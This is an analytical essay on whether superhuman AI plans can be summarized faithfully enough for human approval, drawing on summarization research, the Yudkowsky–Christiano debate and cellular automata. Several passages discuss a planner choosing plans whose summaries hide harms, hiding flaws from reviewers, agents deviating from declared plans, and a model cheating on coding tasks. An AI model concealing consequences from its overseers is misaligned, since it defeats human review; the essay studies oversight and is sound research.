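# Can Superhuman Plans Be Faithfully Summarized for Human Review?

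## What would make a summary of a plan faithful?

In human review of AI plans, an AI system works out a course of action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. This works well enough while the person can read the plan and see where it leads. When the system is much more capable than the person, the person may follow every step and still not know what the whole plan would do, so they have to rely on a description of it. It is an open question whether such a description can be short enough to understand and still contain what the decision depends on. Arguments about this draw on the mathematics of complex systems, game engines, and the errors that language models make.

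Below, "planner" means the AI system that proposes a plan and is much more capable than the people who review the plan. The reviewer is the person or body that approves, rejects or amends the plan. The summary is the description of the plan that the reviewer uses to judge it, whoever wrote that description.

The planner here does what people tell it to do. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, an essay posted to an online forum, recommends building this kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities), with the central goal of doing what its instructors mean and checking with them before doing anything consequential. The essay compares it to a good employee who is told to set up a European division. The employee doesn't commit the company to an elaborate scheme right away, because the boss will want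 to hear about the possible schemes and their side effects first. That is sensible, but it depends heavily on the boss being able to judge the scheme.

As a running example, a regional authority asks a planner to reorganise the region's electricity grid so that power is cheaper and fails less often. The planner proposes 10,000 small changes: switching schedules, transformer settings, maintenance dates, contract terms and a few new power lines. No engineer can work out their combined effect, and the authority receives only a one-page summary.

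### How people review plans now

Systems available in 2026 already do long stretches of work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long a human needs for the tasks they can finish. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the strongest models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's own *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

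People who use these systems have started to review plans instead of the work itself. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, twelve of them at one large technology company. The developers drafted plans with their agents and rarely watched the agents carry them out. Afterwards, several checked the plan instead of the code, and one said, "I just look at the plan." The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, so this shortcut did them little harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a more worrying pattern, in which users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, while the agents produce material faster than anyone can read it.

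The shortcut assumes that the agent does what its plan sets out. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with three open models. Each model wrote a plan and passed it to a general-purpose execution loop, which received the plan but was not required to follow it. On a web-browsing benchmark, the best of the three completed its declared steps in order in 45% of runs, and in only 6% of runs with plans of more than ten steps. Software that forced the model to follow its plan closed the gap by construction, and on another benchmark it raised the success rate from 0.48 to 0.92. Engineers can apparently fix this problem, but the reviewer's difficulty remains, because an agent can execute a plan perfectly and still bring about something the reviewer did not know they had approved.

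Outside evidence is also scarce. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed what AI agents now do with delegated authority and concluded that the range of actions open to agents has grown more convincingly than the evidence that anyone can verify the results. By "verify" they mean checking success, compliance and important side effects against something other than the model's own account.

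### Judging a summary by the verdict

A summary is faithful if it leads the reviewer to the same verdict they would reach if they understood all the plan's consequences. This comparison keeps the reviewer's values fixed and changes only what they know. Where a consequence is uncertain, full understanding means knowing the odds. A summary can fail by leading the reviewer to approve a plan they would have rejected with full understanding, or to reject one they would have approved.

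Hsu and Tan (2021) proposed a similar idea for text summarization in *Decision-Focused Summarization*. When a doctor is assessing a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer, an accurate summary of the medical notes may waste space on a knee injury. They ask instead for "decision faithfulness", meaning that if *f* is the procedure that turns a text into a decision, *f*(summary) should be close to *f*(full text). To test this, they trained a model to predict a restaurant's later Yelp rating from its first ten reviews, then picked out the few sentences that led the model to the same prediction as all ten. Ordinary summarizers, which choose sentences for their general relevance, produced errors more than 100 times as large on that measure. When people were asked which of two restaurants with equal ratings so far would end up ahead, they beat chance only when they read the decision-focused summaries.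 Those summaries were also less grammatical and less coherent than the others, so how well a summary reads is no sign of how well it supports a decision.

The same choice arises in summarizing for investors. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) compares two instructions for compressing a company document into 20 bullet points: to give the 20 most material facts, or to give the points that will lead a reader to the same bearish, neutral or bullish judgment as the whole document.

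Hsu and Tan could train *f* on thousands of restaurants whose later ratings they already knew. No reviewer of a superhuman plan will have comparable data. Nobody has records of the authority fully understanding a 10,000-part grid plan, so nobody can look up the verdict that a summary of one ought to produce. Measuring how close a summary comes to meeting the definition requires cases where someone can find out the consequences another way, such as smaller plans or plans whose results are already in.

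A summary should be judged by whether it leads the reviewer to the right decision, rather than by how much of the plan's content it keeps. Suppose a planner submits 1,000 plans, 50 of which deserve rejection, and the summaries of 10 of those 50 omit the deciding fact. The reviewer then wrongly approves those 10 plans, 1% of everything submitted. Including every other detail in the summaries would not lower that error rate. Dropping nine-tenths of their other content would not raise it, provided the reviewer still rejected the remaining 40 bad plans and approved the good ones.

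The same example shows how overall accuracy can mislead. The reviewer gets the right verdict on 99% of plans, but a reviewer who approved every plan unread would be right on 95%. The share of bad plans that get through, one in five here, is more informative. That share is hard to estimate when most of a planner's plans are good, because there are few bad plans to count, but it matters most if one bad plan can do great damage.

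### One page for 10,000 changes

Some of the pessimism about summaries rests on a feeling that a page holds too little information, but we can estimate how much it holds. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess an unfamiliar text letter by letter. A letter they guess correctly the first time gives them no new information, so the pattern of guesses puts limits on how much information each letter carries. With 100 letters of context, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that estimates from language models lie within Shannon's limits at 100 characters of context and keep decreasing slowly out to about 10,000.

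A 500-word page has about 3,000 characters. At one bit per character, it carries roughly 3,000 bits. Shannon's limits give a range of 1,800 to 3,900 bits, and newer work suggests the true figure is on the low side. Marking each of the 10,000 grid changes as good or bad takes 10,000 bits if the two are equally common, so the page is too small by a factor of three or more.

If only one in a hundred of the 10,000 changes is bad, an ideal code could mark all the bad ones in about 800 bits, which would easily fit on the page. English prose is far less efficient. At ten words per bad change, a 500-word page has room for only 50 of the 100. Marking changes one at a time would also miss harmful interactions. Two switching schedules may each be harmless but together leave a district dependent on a single line in January. Ten thousand changes make almost 50 million pairs, and many more groups of three.

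The verdict, on the other hand, takes only one bit, approve or reject, so a page has far more room than it needs to state it. A planner that knew the authority's values perfectly and reported honestly could just write "approve", and for a reviewer who believed it, this would count as a faithful summary under the definition above. Hardly anyone would call that review, since the authority would have nothing to check. A useful page has to give enough reasons for the verdict that the reviewer can test it against what they know and care about. A page has room for this, but knowing its capacity doesn't help with the difficult part, which is choosing what to say.

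### What the reader fills in

A small field of research has studied the choice directly. It tries to show people an agent's strategy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, through a handful of examples. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) write that people need this when picking between agents, deciding how much freedom to give one, or approving its strategy. Nobody can list what a self-driving car would do in every situation, so the paper recasts the task as choosing a small number *k* of situations and showing the agent's action in each.

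One of their rules for choosing ranks a situation *s* by how much is at stake in it:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the payoff the agent expects from taking action *a* in situation *s* and following its usual strategy afterwards. If the best and worst actions have nearly the same expected payoff, the summary can leave out the situation. People who watched examples picked by this rule judged the agents' abilities more accurately than people who watched baseline examples, and judgments were better still when the examples also had to cover a variety of situations.

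For the grid plan, such a rule would fill the page with the few dozen choices that have the largest stakes, which seems right. But the planner estimates those stakes itself. If its payoff gives no weight to noise near substations, no choice about noise will rank as important, and the page will omit it even if the authority would have cared a great deal.

The reviewer guesses at the other 9,900 or so changes from the ones in the summary. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) studied two ways of guessing. A reader may expect the agent to do in a new situation whatever it did in the most similar example, or may infer the agent's goal and predict what would serve it. The researchers built summaries for each kind of reader and tested them on simulated readers of both kinds. In a small grid of coloured tiles, readers given the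 summary made for them predicted the agent's move in 78% or 100% of test cases, depending on the kind of reader. With the summary made for the other kind, the figures were 11% and 22%. Random guessing gives 20%, so a summary made for the wrong kind of reader was about as useful as no summary, even though every example in it was accurate.

The mismatch was not always so harmful. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019), a related paper, found some summaries that worked fairly well for both kinds of simulated reader in a Pac-Man game and an HIV treatment simulator, but none that did in the tile grid.

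The first of these papers also reports a study with 147 people recruited online, whose results were less clear. On the HIV simulator, most participants imitated. Those given the summary built for imitators predicted 45% of the agent's actions, against 33% for those given the other summary and 25% for chance. In the tile grid, the choice of summary made no difference (38% against 37%). Some participants decided that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions had told them that it steered only by the colour of the tiles. The exact figures deserve little weight, because these were toy problems with paid volunteers and the effect appeared in only one of the two settings. But even the readers given the better summary were wrong more than half the time, though the summaries contained no false statements.

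For the grid plan, this means that a summary's faithfulness depends on the reader as well as the text. Suppose the page describes twenty typical changes and says that the aim is to cut energy losses. An engineer may infer that the planner will run old transformers harder, and ask about it. A council member may infer that the remaining changes resemble those twenty. The same page could lead one to the right verdict and the other to the wrong one. Amir and colleagues suggest testing how a user extrapolates from a few simple examples and adjusting the summary to fit. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for ignoring what the reader already believes. Both ideas are easier to apply to a game than to a public authority with several members.

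### Four ways to fail

The page about the grid could let the authority down in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

A faithful one-page summary of the plan may not be possible. If its effects depend on the fine detail of all 10,000 changes, even an honest and skilled writer would have to leave out something that matters.

A plan may have a short description that relies on concepts the reviewer lacks. For example, the whole danger of a plan might come from one pattern in how loads shift between substations, which the planner tracks but no engineer has named. One sentence would be enough to explain the danger to a reader who had the concept. Other readers would find that sentence meaningless or, worse, mistake the pattern for something familiar and be misled.

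The page may omit or distort something it could have conveyed accurately. An omission leaves out a consequence that would matter to the verdict, such as the district's dependence on one line in January. A distortion states a consequence wrongly, too strongly or too weakly, as when the page mentions the district but calls the risk slight. Neither requires intent to deceive, and language models do both in ordinary summaries.

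The problem may instead lie in how the plan was selected. Suppose the planner drafted a thousand grid plans and submitted the one whose summary was most likely to win approval. Every sentence in that summary may be true, but the selection favours plans whose harms the summary does not reveal, because a plan with a visible harm would have lost to one of these. Writing the summary better does not help much with this.

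## Are the effects of a superhuman plan beyond human understanding?

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Much of the list is about how hard it is to give an AI system the right goals, but in a few items he claims that people can't work out what a superhuman plan would do even with the whole plan in front of them. If that is right, a reviewer can only trust the planner, and the length of the summary hardly matters.

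Taken apart, the argument goes like this:

1. The planner searches options that people never consider, so nobody can go through the possibilities it went through.
2. Its outputs act through the real world, which people only partly understand, before they have the effects that matter.
3. A plan that people could not have made themselves relies on something the planner has found out about the world and they have not.
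4. So people can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do, and can't check it before it runs.

Yudkowsky adds that if you can foresee every effect of an AI system's actions in some domain, the system must be much weaker than people in that domain.

Yudkowsky gives the example of showing an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. Even if that person had the correct design in advance, they couldn't tell from it why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on laws of physics they have never heard of. Yudkowsky uses the example to make a narrower argument, that people can't safely confine a superintelligence and just talk to it. Nobody understands human minds well either, so a strategy for manipulating them could look as baffling as the air conditioner. But the example also applies to plans in general.

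He limits the claim to what he calls pivotal acts, actions drastic enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. His stock example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He also doesn't say that any of this is impossible in principle. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. Reorganising a region's electricity grid is a much smaller job than burning every GPU, so the argument could fail for the grid even if it holds for the GPUs.

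### Does a reviewer have to foresee everything?

The premise about unseen options is true but gives the argument little support. The grid authority has to judge one plan, and the millions of others that the planner considered and dropped don't change what this one will do. They matter only if the authority would reject a decent plan on learning that a better one existed.

The premise about the half-known world is also true, and it applies to human plans too. When a regulator approves a drug, nobody has traced the molecule through every tissue. Doctors have given it to a few thousand people and compared them with a few thousand who didn't get it. The regulator then has a good idea of whether the drug does more good than harm, without knowing most of what it does. So people who can't foresee every effect of a plan may still be able to judge it.

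Yudkowsky would answer that a drug trial works because a bad drug harms a limited number of people before the doctors stop. Nobody gets to learn from a sufficiently catastrophic error, as an early item on his list says, so a plan that could kill everyone has to be right the first time. He is correct about plans like that. The grid authority could try the new schedules in one district for a winter, and probably should, although that trial can't reveal a failure that happens only when all the districts use them at once.

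People also judge things they don't understand by limiting what those things can do. Someone who doesn't know how an appliance works can still put a fuse on its circuit and know that it can't draw much more current than the fuse allows. This works only for dangers they already know about, and a fuse wouldn't stop the appliance from leaking gas, for example.

### What the reader of the design is missing

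The argument depends mostly on the premise about missing knowledge, which Yudkowsky words loosely enough to cover two situations. He writes that the planner knows, at the least, that "some action sequence results in the world we want." It might know this because it has discovered a new law of nature, or only because it has worked out what many familiar facts together imply.

A thirteenth-century reader of an air conditioner's design would be missing only a couple of physical laws. A liquid takes in heat when it evaporates and gives it back when the vapour condenses. Compressing a vapour makes it hotter and lets it condense somewhere warm. The machine evaporates a fluid indoors, then pumps out the vapour and compresses it until it condenses outside, which carries heat out of the room. The reader could test both laws without an air conditioner. They already know that wet skin feels cold in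 the wind, and if a smith could make a tight enough piston, they could feel the cylinder warm up when someone rammed the piston down. After a few tests like these, they could predict that the air will come out cold without having to trust whoever brought the design.

Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American officer of the Second World War, said that the bomb would "never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." The bomb worked on principles that explosives experts had no reason to know, but physicists had already tested those principles separately, so Leahy could have gone through the evidence one piece at a time. In 1939 physicists measured the neutrons that a splitting uranium nucleus releases, and in 1942 they ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago.

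But an air conditioner does more than cool a room. From about 1930, manufacturers filled cooling machines with chlorofluorocarbons, which replaced poisonous or flammable gases and seemed harmless. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. A reader who had tested every fact about evaporation and compression would not have learned this or had any reason to ask about it. Nobody was hiding the problem in 1930, because nobody knew about it. A superhuman planner might know about such a problem, and whether human reviewers found out could then depend on whether the summary mentioned it.

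Yudkowsky's example of a textbook from the future supports the idea that missing knowledge can come in small pieces. He compares the simple ideas it would contain to a change in how engineers build neural networks. For decades most networks used a fragile formula called the sigmoid, until researchers found that max(x, 0) works much better. The new formula fits on one line, and anyone can test it by training a network each way. We would presumably trust the textbook, but if a planner supplied the ideas, we would have to test each one and would still wonder what it had left out.

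### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argued mainly from experience that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost any area of research and development.

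When a commenter asked for examples, Christiano said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea in their field without being able to come up with one. He thought it easier to verify that a programmer has done a good job than to write the software, provided you can run it, get clear explanations and ask for good tests. He also said it is easier to see that general relativity explains the observations than to invent the theory, and much easier to tell that someone has built a good GPU or quantum computer than to build one.

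These examples are convincing, but most involve a finished thing that the checker can try out. Christiano called the hardware example completely clear if you can experiment on the computer, but said only that the point was almost certainly true of a design and manufacturing process, where he had less firsthand experience. A reviewer deciding on a plan is like someone judging the design, because the redesigned grid doesn't exist yet.

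He also doubted that the planner's knowledge would be so alien. AI systems may learn much of how to think by predicting what humans write, and may gain scientific knowledge through experiment and argument, much as people do. In that case a scientist could follow most of the planner's discoveries, given a decent explanation. Whether people can learn the concepts a planner develops in other ways is a separate question.

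Checking a plan can be easier than producing it and still take too long. If a plan contains work that would take people 10,000 years, and checking takes a hundredth of the effort, the checking would still take them a century. Even if Christiano's observation is true in every field, the reviewer could still be far behind unless AI systems did most of the checking too.

### Knowing what to ask

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, objects to Christiano's claim more directly. He argues that in most fields the hard part of expertise is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, and people without the expertise can't check for what they don't know to look for. For example, anyone who hires a programmer to break into a system as a security test can see whether the break-in worked. But a client who has never maintained software won't think to ask, as a good programmer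 would, whether the next person can understand and modify the code.

Wentworth also gives everyday examples. He has often noticed his neck getting sore at a desk and realised only after moving around a little that the screen was badly placed. He hadn't noticed sooner because he automatically bends his neck to see the screen. He thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it needed to be, in ways he hadn't noticed when buying it. One of the products he and Christiano argued about is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It passes the obvious test of blowing cold air into the room, but it also blows some of the room's air outdoors through the hose, and warm air from outside leaks in to replace it.

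Some of this misses Christiano's point. A bad chair is still easier to assess than to make, and most people are better off buying chairs than building them. Wentworth accepts that many properties are easy to check, but he worries that these don't include everything we care about, and that with a dangerous AI system a single unchecked property may be enough to kill us.

That worry seems too strong for the grid plan, since few of its possible failures would be fatal and the authority could reverse most of the changes.

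Wentworth and Christiano disagreed about how much an occasional missed error matters. Wentworth said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing a mistake carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if making a mistake carried the death penalty, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough for delegating work to AI. That is reasonable for a long series of modest tasks, where a planner that cheats will eventually get caught, but much less reassuring for a single plan that can't be undone.

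### Kempe's proof

The history of the four colour theorem shows how a flaw can survive even when nobody is trying to hide it. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. He removed a region with at most five neighbours (every map has one), coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and put the region back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he had to free one. To do this, he picked two colours, say red and green, followed the connected patch of red and green regions outward from one neighbour, and swapped the two colours throughout the patch.

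When the missing region has four neighbours, this always works. With five, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Either swap is safe by itself, but making one can change the patch the other depends on, which can leave two neighbouring regions the same colour.

Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which the double swap fails, and showed that Kempe's method still proves the weaker result that five colours are enough. The original theorem is true, but it had no valid proof until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced one in 1976 with the help of a computer.

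Kempe had written out his reasoning, and his readers were professional mathematicians, but they missed a clash between two steps that were harmless separately. Two switching schedules could clash in the same way and leave a district dependent on one line in January. Finding the flaw took eleven years, but once Heawood had drawn his map, any patient reader could confirm it, probably in an afternoon. It is hard to know how much weight to give the case, because little depended on the proof and people were not searching for mistakes in it all that time.

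Kempe was also honest. A planner that wanted to mislead its reviewers would hide a single flaw where they were least likely to look, so they would have to search everywhere. Yudkowsky similarly argues that you couldn't guarantee the safety of a plan from a human as smart as you who was trying to fool you. The possibility of deception is the best objection to Christiano's list, because scientists and chip designers mostly aren't trying to fool their colleagues.

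Christiano's reply relies on the same asymmetry as Heawood's map. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but easy to confirm a correct report of one, because someone can use the hole to break in. So AI systems could search for flaws and people could confirm them. After looking at some results from a contest for writing innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, he found that laypeople could see the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Wentworth pointed to juries, which he said reach unreliable verdicts even after hearing each side's lawyers attack the other's case.

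Christiano thought it was obviously easier to fool evaluators than to do good work when the evaluation is short. He expected this to reverse quickly as the evaluation got longer and well-informed critics joined in. His concession about short evaluations applies to a council member who has a one-page summary and no critics.

### The argument in 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, applies the argument to AI systems' proposals for making more powerful AI systems safe. They say AI safety research is too immature for people to tell which of these proposals are right, whereas in 2022 Yudkowsky had stressed the complexity of the outside world. Researchers haven't shown that they can tell good plans from bad ones even when the plans come from other humans, nobody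 is trying to trick them, and they have years to think. Sending flawed proposals back doesn't help much, because the AI system can keep revising until the proposal is too complicated for the developers to find its flaws.

The supplement also gives the example of passwords. A string of ordinary words is easier to remember than a short jumble of symbols and much harder for a machine to guess. A well-known 2011 comic estimated the guessing times at 550 years and three days. The person who wrote the American guidelines that called for jumbles apologised in 2017, but banks were still demanding them in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that bank executives can't tell which expert to believe, or that good passwords don't affect profits much. Either way, large institutions got it wrong for years even though the arithmetic was simple, public and easy to check. A public authority reviewing a superhuman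 plan could fail in the same way.

Critics of the book, including Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objected that its case depends on unresolved questions. Josh Clymer's reply, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, addresses checking most directly. He thinks people will never need to evaluate a vastly superhuman plan themselves. In his proposal, they check an AI system only slightly more capable than they are, which then checks a slightly more capable one, and so on, so the checking effort grows with the difficulty. In his example, if superintelligences were building structures around the sun to collect its energy, slightly weaker superintelligences would oversee them.

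This might work, but the human reviewer would then be approving the plan because they trusted a chain of AI systems, and would receive only a summary from the top of the chain. One commenter objected that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, so the chain's first link was already in doubt. Yudkowsky had mocked an earlier version of the idea as people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140.

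Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* takes a position between these. Carlsmith is optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal proofs, since humanity has a good record of judging ordinary science. He worries about conceptual research, where the main way to check a claim is to think about it. He also points out that we rarely judge work on its content alone. We trust a colleague's paper partly because we have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do it well, and this kind of evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. A reviewer who knows little about how a plan was produced has to rely more on the plan itself.

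### Testing one fact at a time

Yudkowsky and Christiano would probably agree that once someone has stated the physical laws behind the air conditioner, the thirteenth-century reader can test those laws and then judge whether the machine will cool the room. They disagree about how many superhuman plans exploit only regularities that can be stated and tested one at a time.

Suppose the grid plan relies on a discovery, such as that a common type of transformer wears out much more slowly if its load rises and falls in a certain rhythm. The planner can state this in a sentence. The authority can pay a laboratory to test it by running twenty transformers with that rhythm and twenty without, and doesn't have to understand the metallurgy or trust the planner to do so. If the result holds up, the engineers can use it to check the parts of the plan that depend on it.

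This procedure tests every fact on the list but doesn't show whether the list is complete. Chlorofluorocarbons would have passed every test that anyone in 1930 thought to run. Reviewers can reduce the risk of omissions by asking the planner what else it knows or by having other AI systems look for what is missing, but these methods depend on honest answers or good critics.

The procedure fails altogether if the plan uses no new regularity. Engineers may already know how every switch, cable and transformer behaves, and lack only the result of combining 10,000 choices about them. The planner then has no separate fact for the authority to test, only its claim that the whole plan works. The authority can test that claim in simulation if its simulator covers whatever causes the trouble. Otherwise its only test is to run the plan. Whether that is ever strictly unavoidable depends on how well a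 simpler process can predict a complicated one.

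## Does computational irreducibility rule out short descriptions?

People have studied this question most carefully in cellular automata, which are about the simplest systems that can behave in complicated ways. Picture a row of squares, each black (1) or white (0). At every step, each square takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three squares have eight possible combinations, so a rule is just a list of eight answers, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such lists. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded a software company, numbers them by reading the eight answers as a binary number. Here are four of them:

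| Left, middle and right square now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle square next, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle square next, rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle square next, rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle square next, rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 90, started from a single black square, produces nested triangles that you can predict with a shortcut. The black squares match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, so you can find the colour of any square in the millionth row by comparing two binary numbers of about twenty digits.

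Rule 30 looks just as simple in the table. From a single black square it produces the rows 111, 11001, and 1101111. The column through the starting square begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and keeps looking random. Nobody knows a much faster way to find the millionth entry than computing a million rows. Wolfram calls a process like this computationally irreducible, meaning that you can find its exact outcome only by running it or doing an equal amount of work. He thinks such processes are common in nature.

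The computational irreducibility of Rule 30 is mostly a conjecture. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered prizes for settling whether the rule's centre column is random in various senses. Silicon UK's *stephen wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in rule 30 contest* lists the three questions, worth $10,000 each. The last is whether finding the *n*th entry always takes an amount of work at least proportional to *n*. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some easy shortcuts but doesn't answer any of the three questions. It shows that a simple machine that reads the binary digits of the row number, lowest digit first, and then gives the colour would need at least 8,191 internal states.

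Rule 110 is usually cited as a proven case of computational irreducibility because, given enough time, it can carry out any computation a computer can. But researchers disagree about whether that is enough to prove irreducibility. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) defines irreducibility more strictly and lists rule 110 among the candidates that nobody has yet shown to meet its definition.

### From automata to AI

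Wolfram applies computational irreducibility to AI systems in an interview excerpted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*. He says that however carefully people write constraints for AI, "there will always be an unexpected consequence", because nobody can readily predict the computation that follows. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) argues that no finite hierarchy of control can guarantee that an advanced AI system is fully predictable or aligned, and recommends letting many AI systems with different goals keep each other in check.

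Both claims are plausible if they mean that nobody can foresee everything. A reviewer needs to foresee much less, as the drug trial example showed. One reader of the interview replied that engineers and social scientists also face countless variables, yet they still estimate which option is better on average.

Wolfram agrees that irreducible systems leave room for prediction. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) he writes that any irreducible system also contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behaviour that someone can work out with limited effort. He thinks science has mostly been a search for these pockets. To test whether a neural network could find some, he trained one with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton, showing it the first half of each run and having it guess the second half. It did well where the pattern was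 simple, which illustrates what a pocket is like. Elsewhere its guesses were only vaguely right, and once a guess went slightly wrong, everything after it got worse. The network was tiny by 2026 standards, so we can infer little from this test about what a superhuman planner could find.

### Running first or simplifying first

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld searched systematically for such pockets. They tried to coarse-grain each of the 256 rules by replacing every block of *N* squares with a single square and finding a new rule that predicts how the simplified row changes.

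They were strict about what counted as success. Call the original rule A, the new rule B and the simplification P. For every possible starting row *a*:

P(the result of running A on *a* for *N* steps) = the result of running B on P(*a*) for one step

Running the detailed system and then simplifying the result must give the same row as simplifying first and running only the simple system. If this holds for one step of B, it holds for any number of steps, since you can apply it again to each new row. For the grid plan, the authority could simulate all 10,000 changes and then summarize the outcome on one page, or it could start from a one-page description and work out what happens next from that alone. If the two results always matched, the page would lose nothing that it is meant to cover.

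Rule 146 is complicated enough to look random, but it meets this condition. If we group its squares in threes and call a group 1 only if all three squares are 1, a group's state three steps later depends on that group and its two neighbors, nine squares in all.

Suppose three squares in a row are all 1. Five squares one step earlier determined them, as three overlapping triples, and each triple must have produced a 1. The table shows that rule 146 produces a 1 only from 111, 100 and 001, so no triple that begins with 01 produces a 1. If the first triple was 001, the second began with 01, which is impossible. If the first triple was 100, the second began with 00, so it must have been 001. Then the third began with 01, which is also impossible. The first triple must therefore have been 111. The second then began with 11, so it was 111 too, and so was the third. All five squares were therefore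 1.

By the same reasoning, the step before that must have had seven 1s in a row, and the step before that nine. Conversely, nine 1s in a row always leave seven, then five, then three. So a group is 1 after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were 1 at the start, which is rule 128.

Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut, because a solid black stretch loses one square at each end at every step. You can now predict some of rule 146's behavior without running it. A solid stretch of 90 black squares will be gone after 45 steps, whatever happens around it, and no new stretch of three or more black squares will ever form.

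But not every way of simplifying rule 146 works. Suppose you instead call a group 1 if it contains *at least one* 1. The starting rows 001 000 100 and 001 000 001 then both simplify to 1, 0, 1. After three steps, the middle group is 000 in the first case and 100 in the second, so no rule that uses only the simplified groups can predict both correctly. If the 1s were houses without power and the groups were streets, a short description could let you predict exactly when a whole street would be dark, but you couldn't use this grouping to predict whether any house on it would be dark.

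Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), similarly concludes that the system limits which simplified descriptions will work, and that people choose among the ones that do according to what interests them.

### What the 240 successes are worth

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them made by swapping left with right or black with white. The researchers didn't know whether the failures came from "limited computing power or from something deeper", but in the longer paper they suspected computing power.

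The search gets much harder as blocks get larger. There are about 65,000 possible two-colour simplifications for blocks of four squares, and more than four billion for blocks of five. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a program that discards hopeless candidates early, and used a laptop to search every simplification from one of the 256 rules to another for blocks of up to seven. They found new ones for blocks of five and six and none for seven, and still found none for the same 16 rules. Blocks of eight or more might work for those rules, and nobody has a general method for proving that they don't.

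Even rule 30 may allow a rougher description, since half of the squares in its centre column seem to be black in the long run. Proving this is the subject of Wolfram's second prize question. The description is short and probably accurate, but it is no use for finding the colour of a particular square.

Some of the 240 successes are trivial. Under rule 110, the pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. If you label a block of five cells 1 when it reads 01010 and 0 otherwise, every block is 0 from the first step onwards. This meets the condition perfectly but tells you almost nothing about rule 110, which can run any computer program. Many of the simplifications that Song and Grochow added are of this kind.

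Israeli and Goldenfeld found descriptions of rule 110 that keep everything that matters to its long-term behaviour but are barely shorter than the original. With blocks of six, they could merge only two of the 64 possible blocks into one. With blocks of twelve, they could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096, a little over a quarter. They expected the savings to keep growing with larger blocks. At the sizes they tried, though, the only very short descriptions of rule 110 left out nearly everything.

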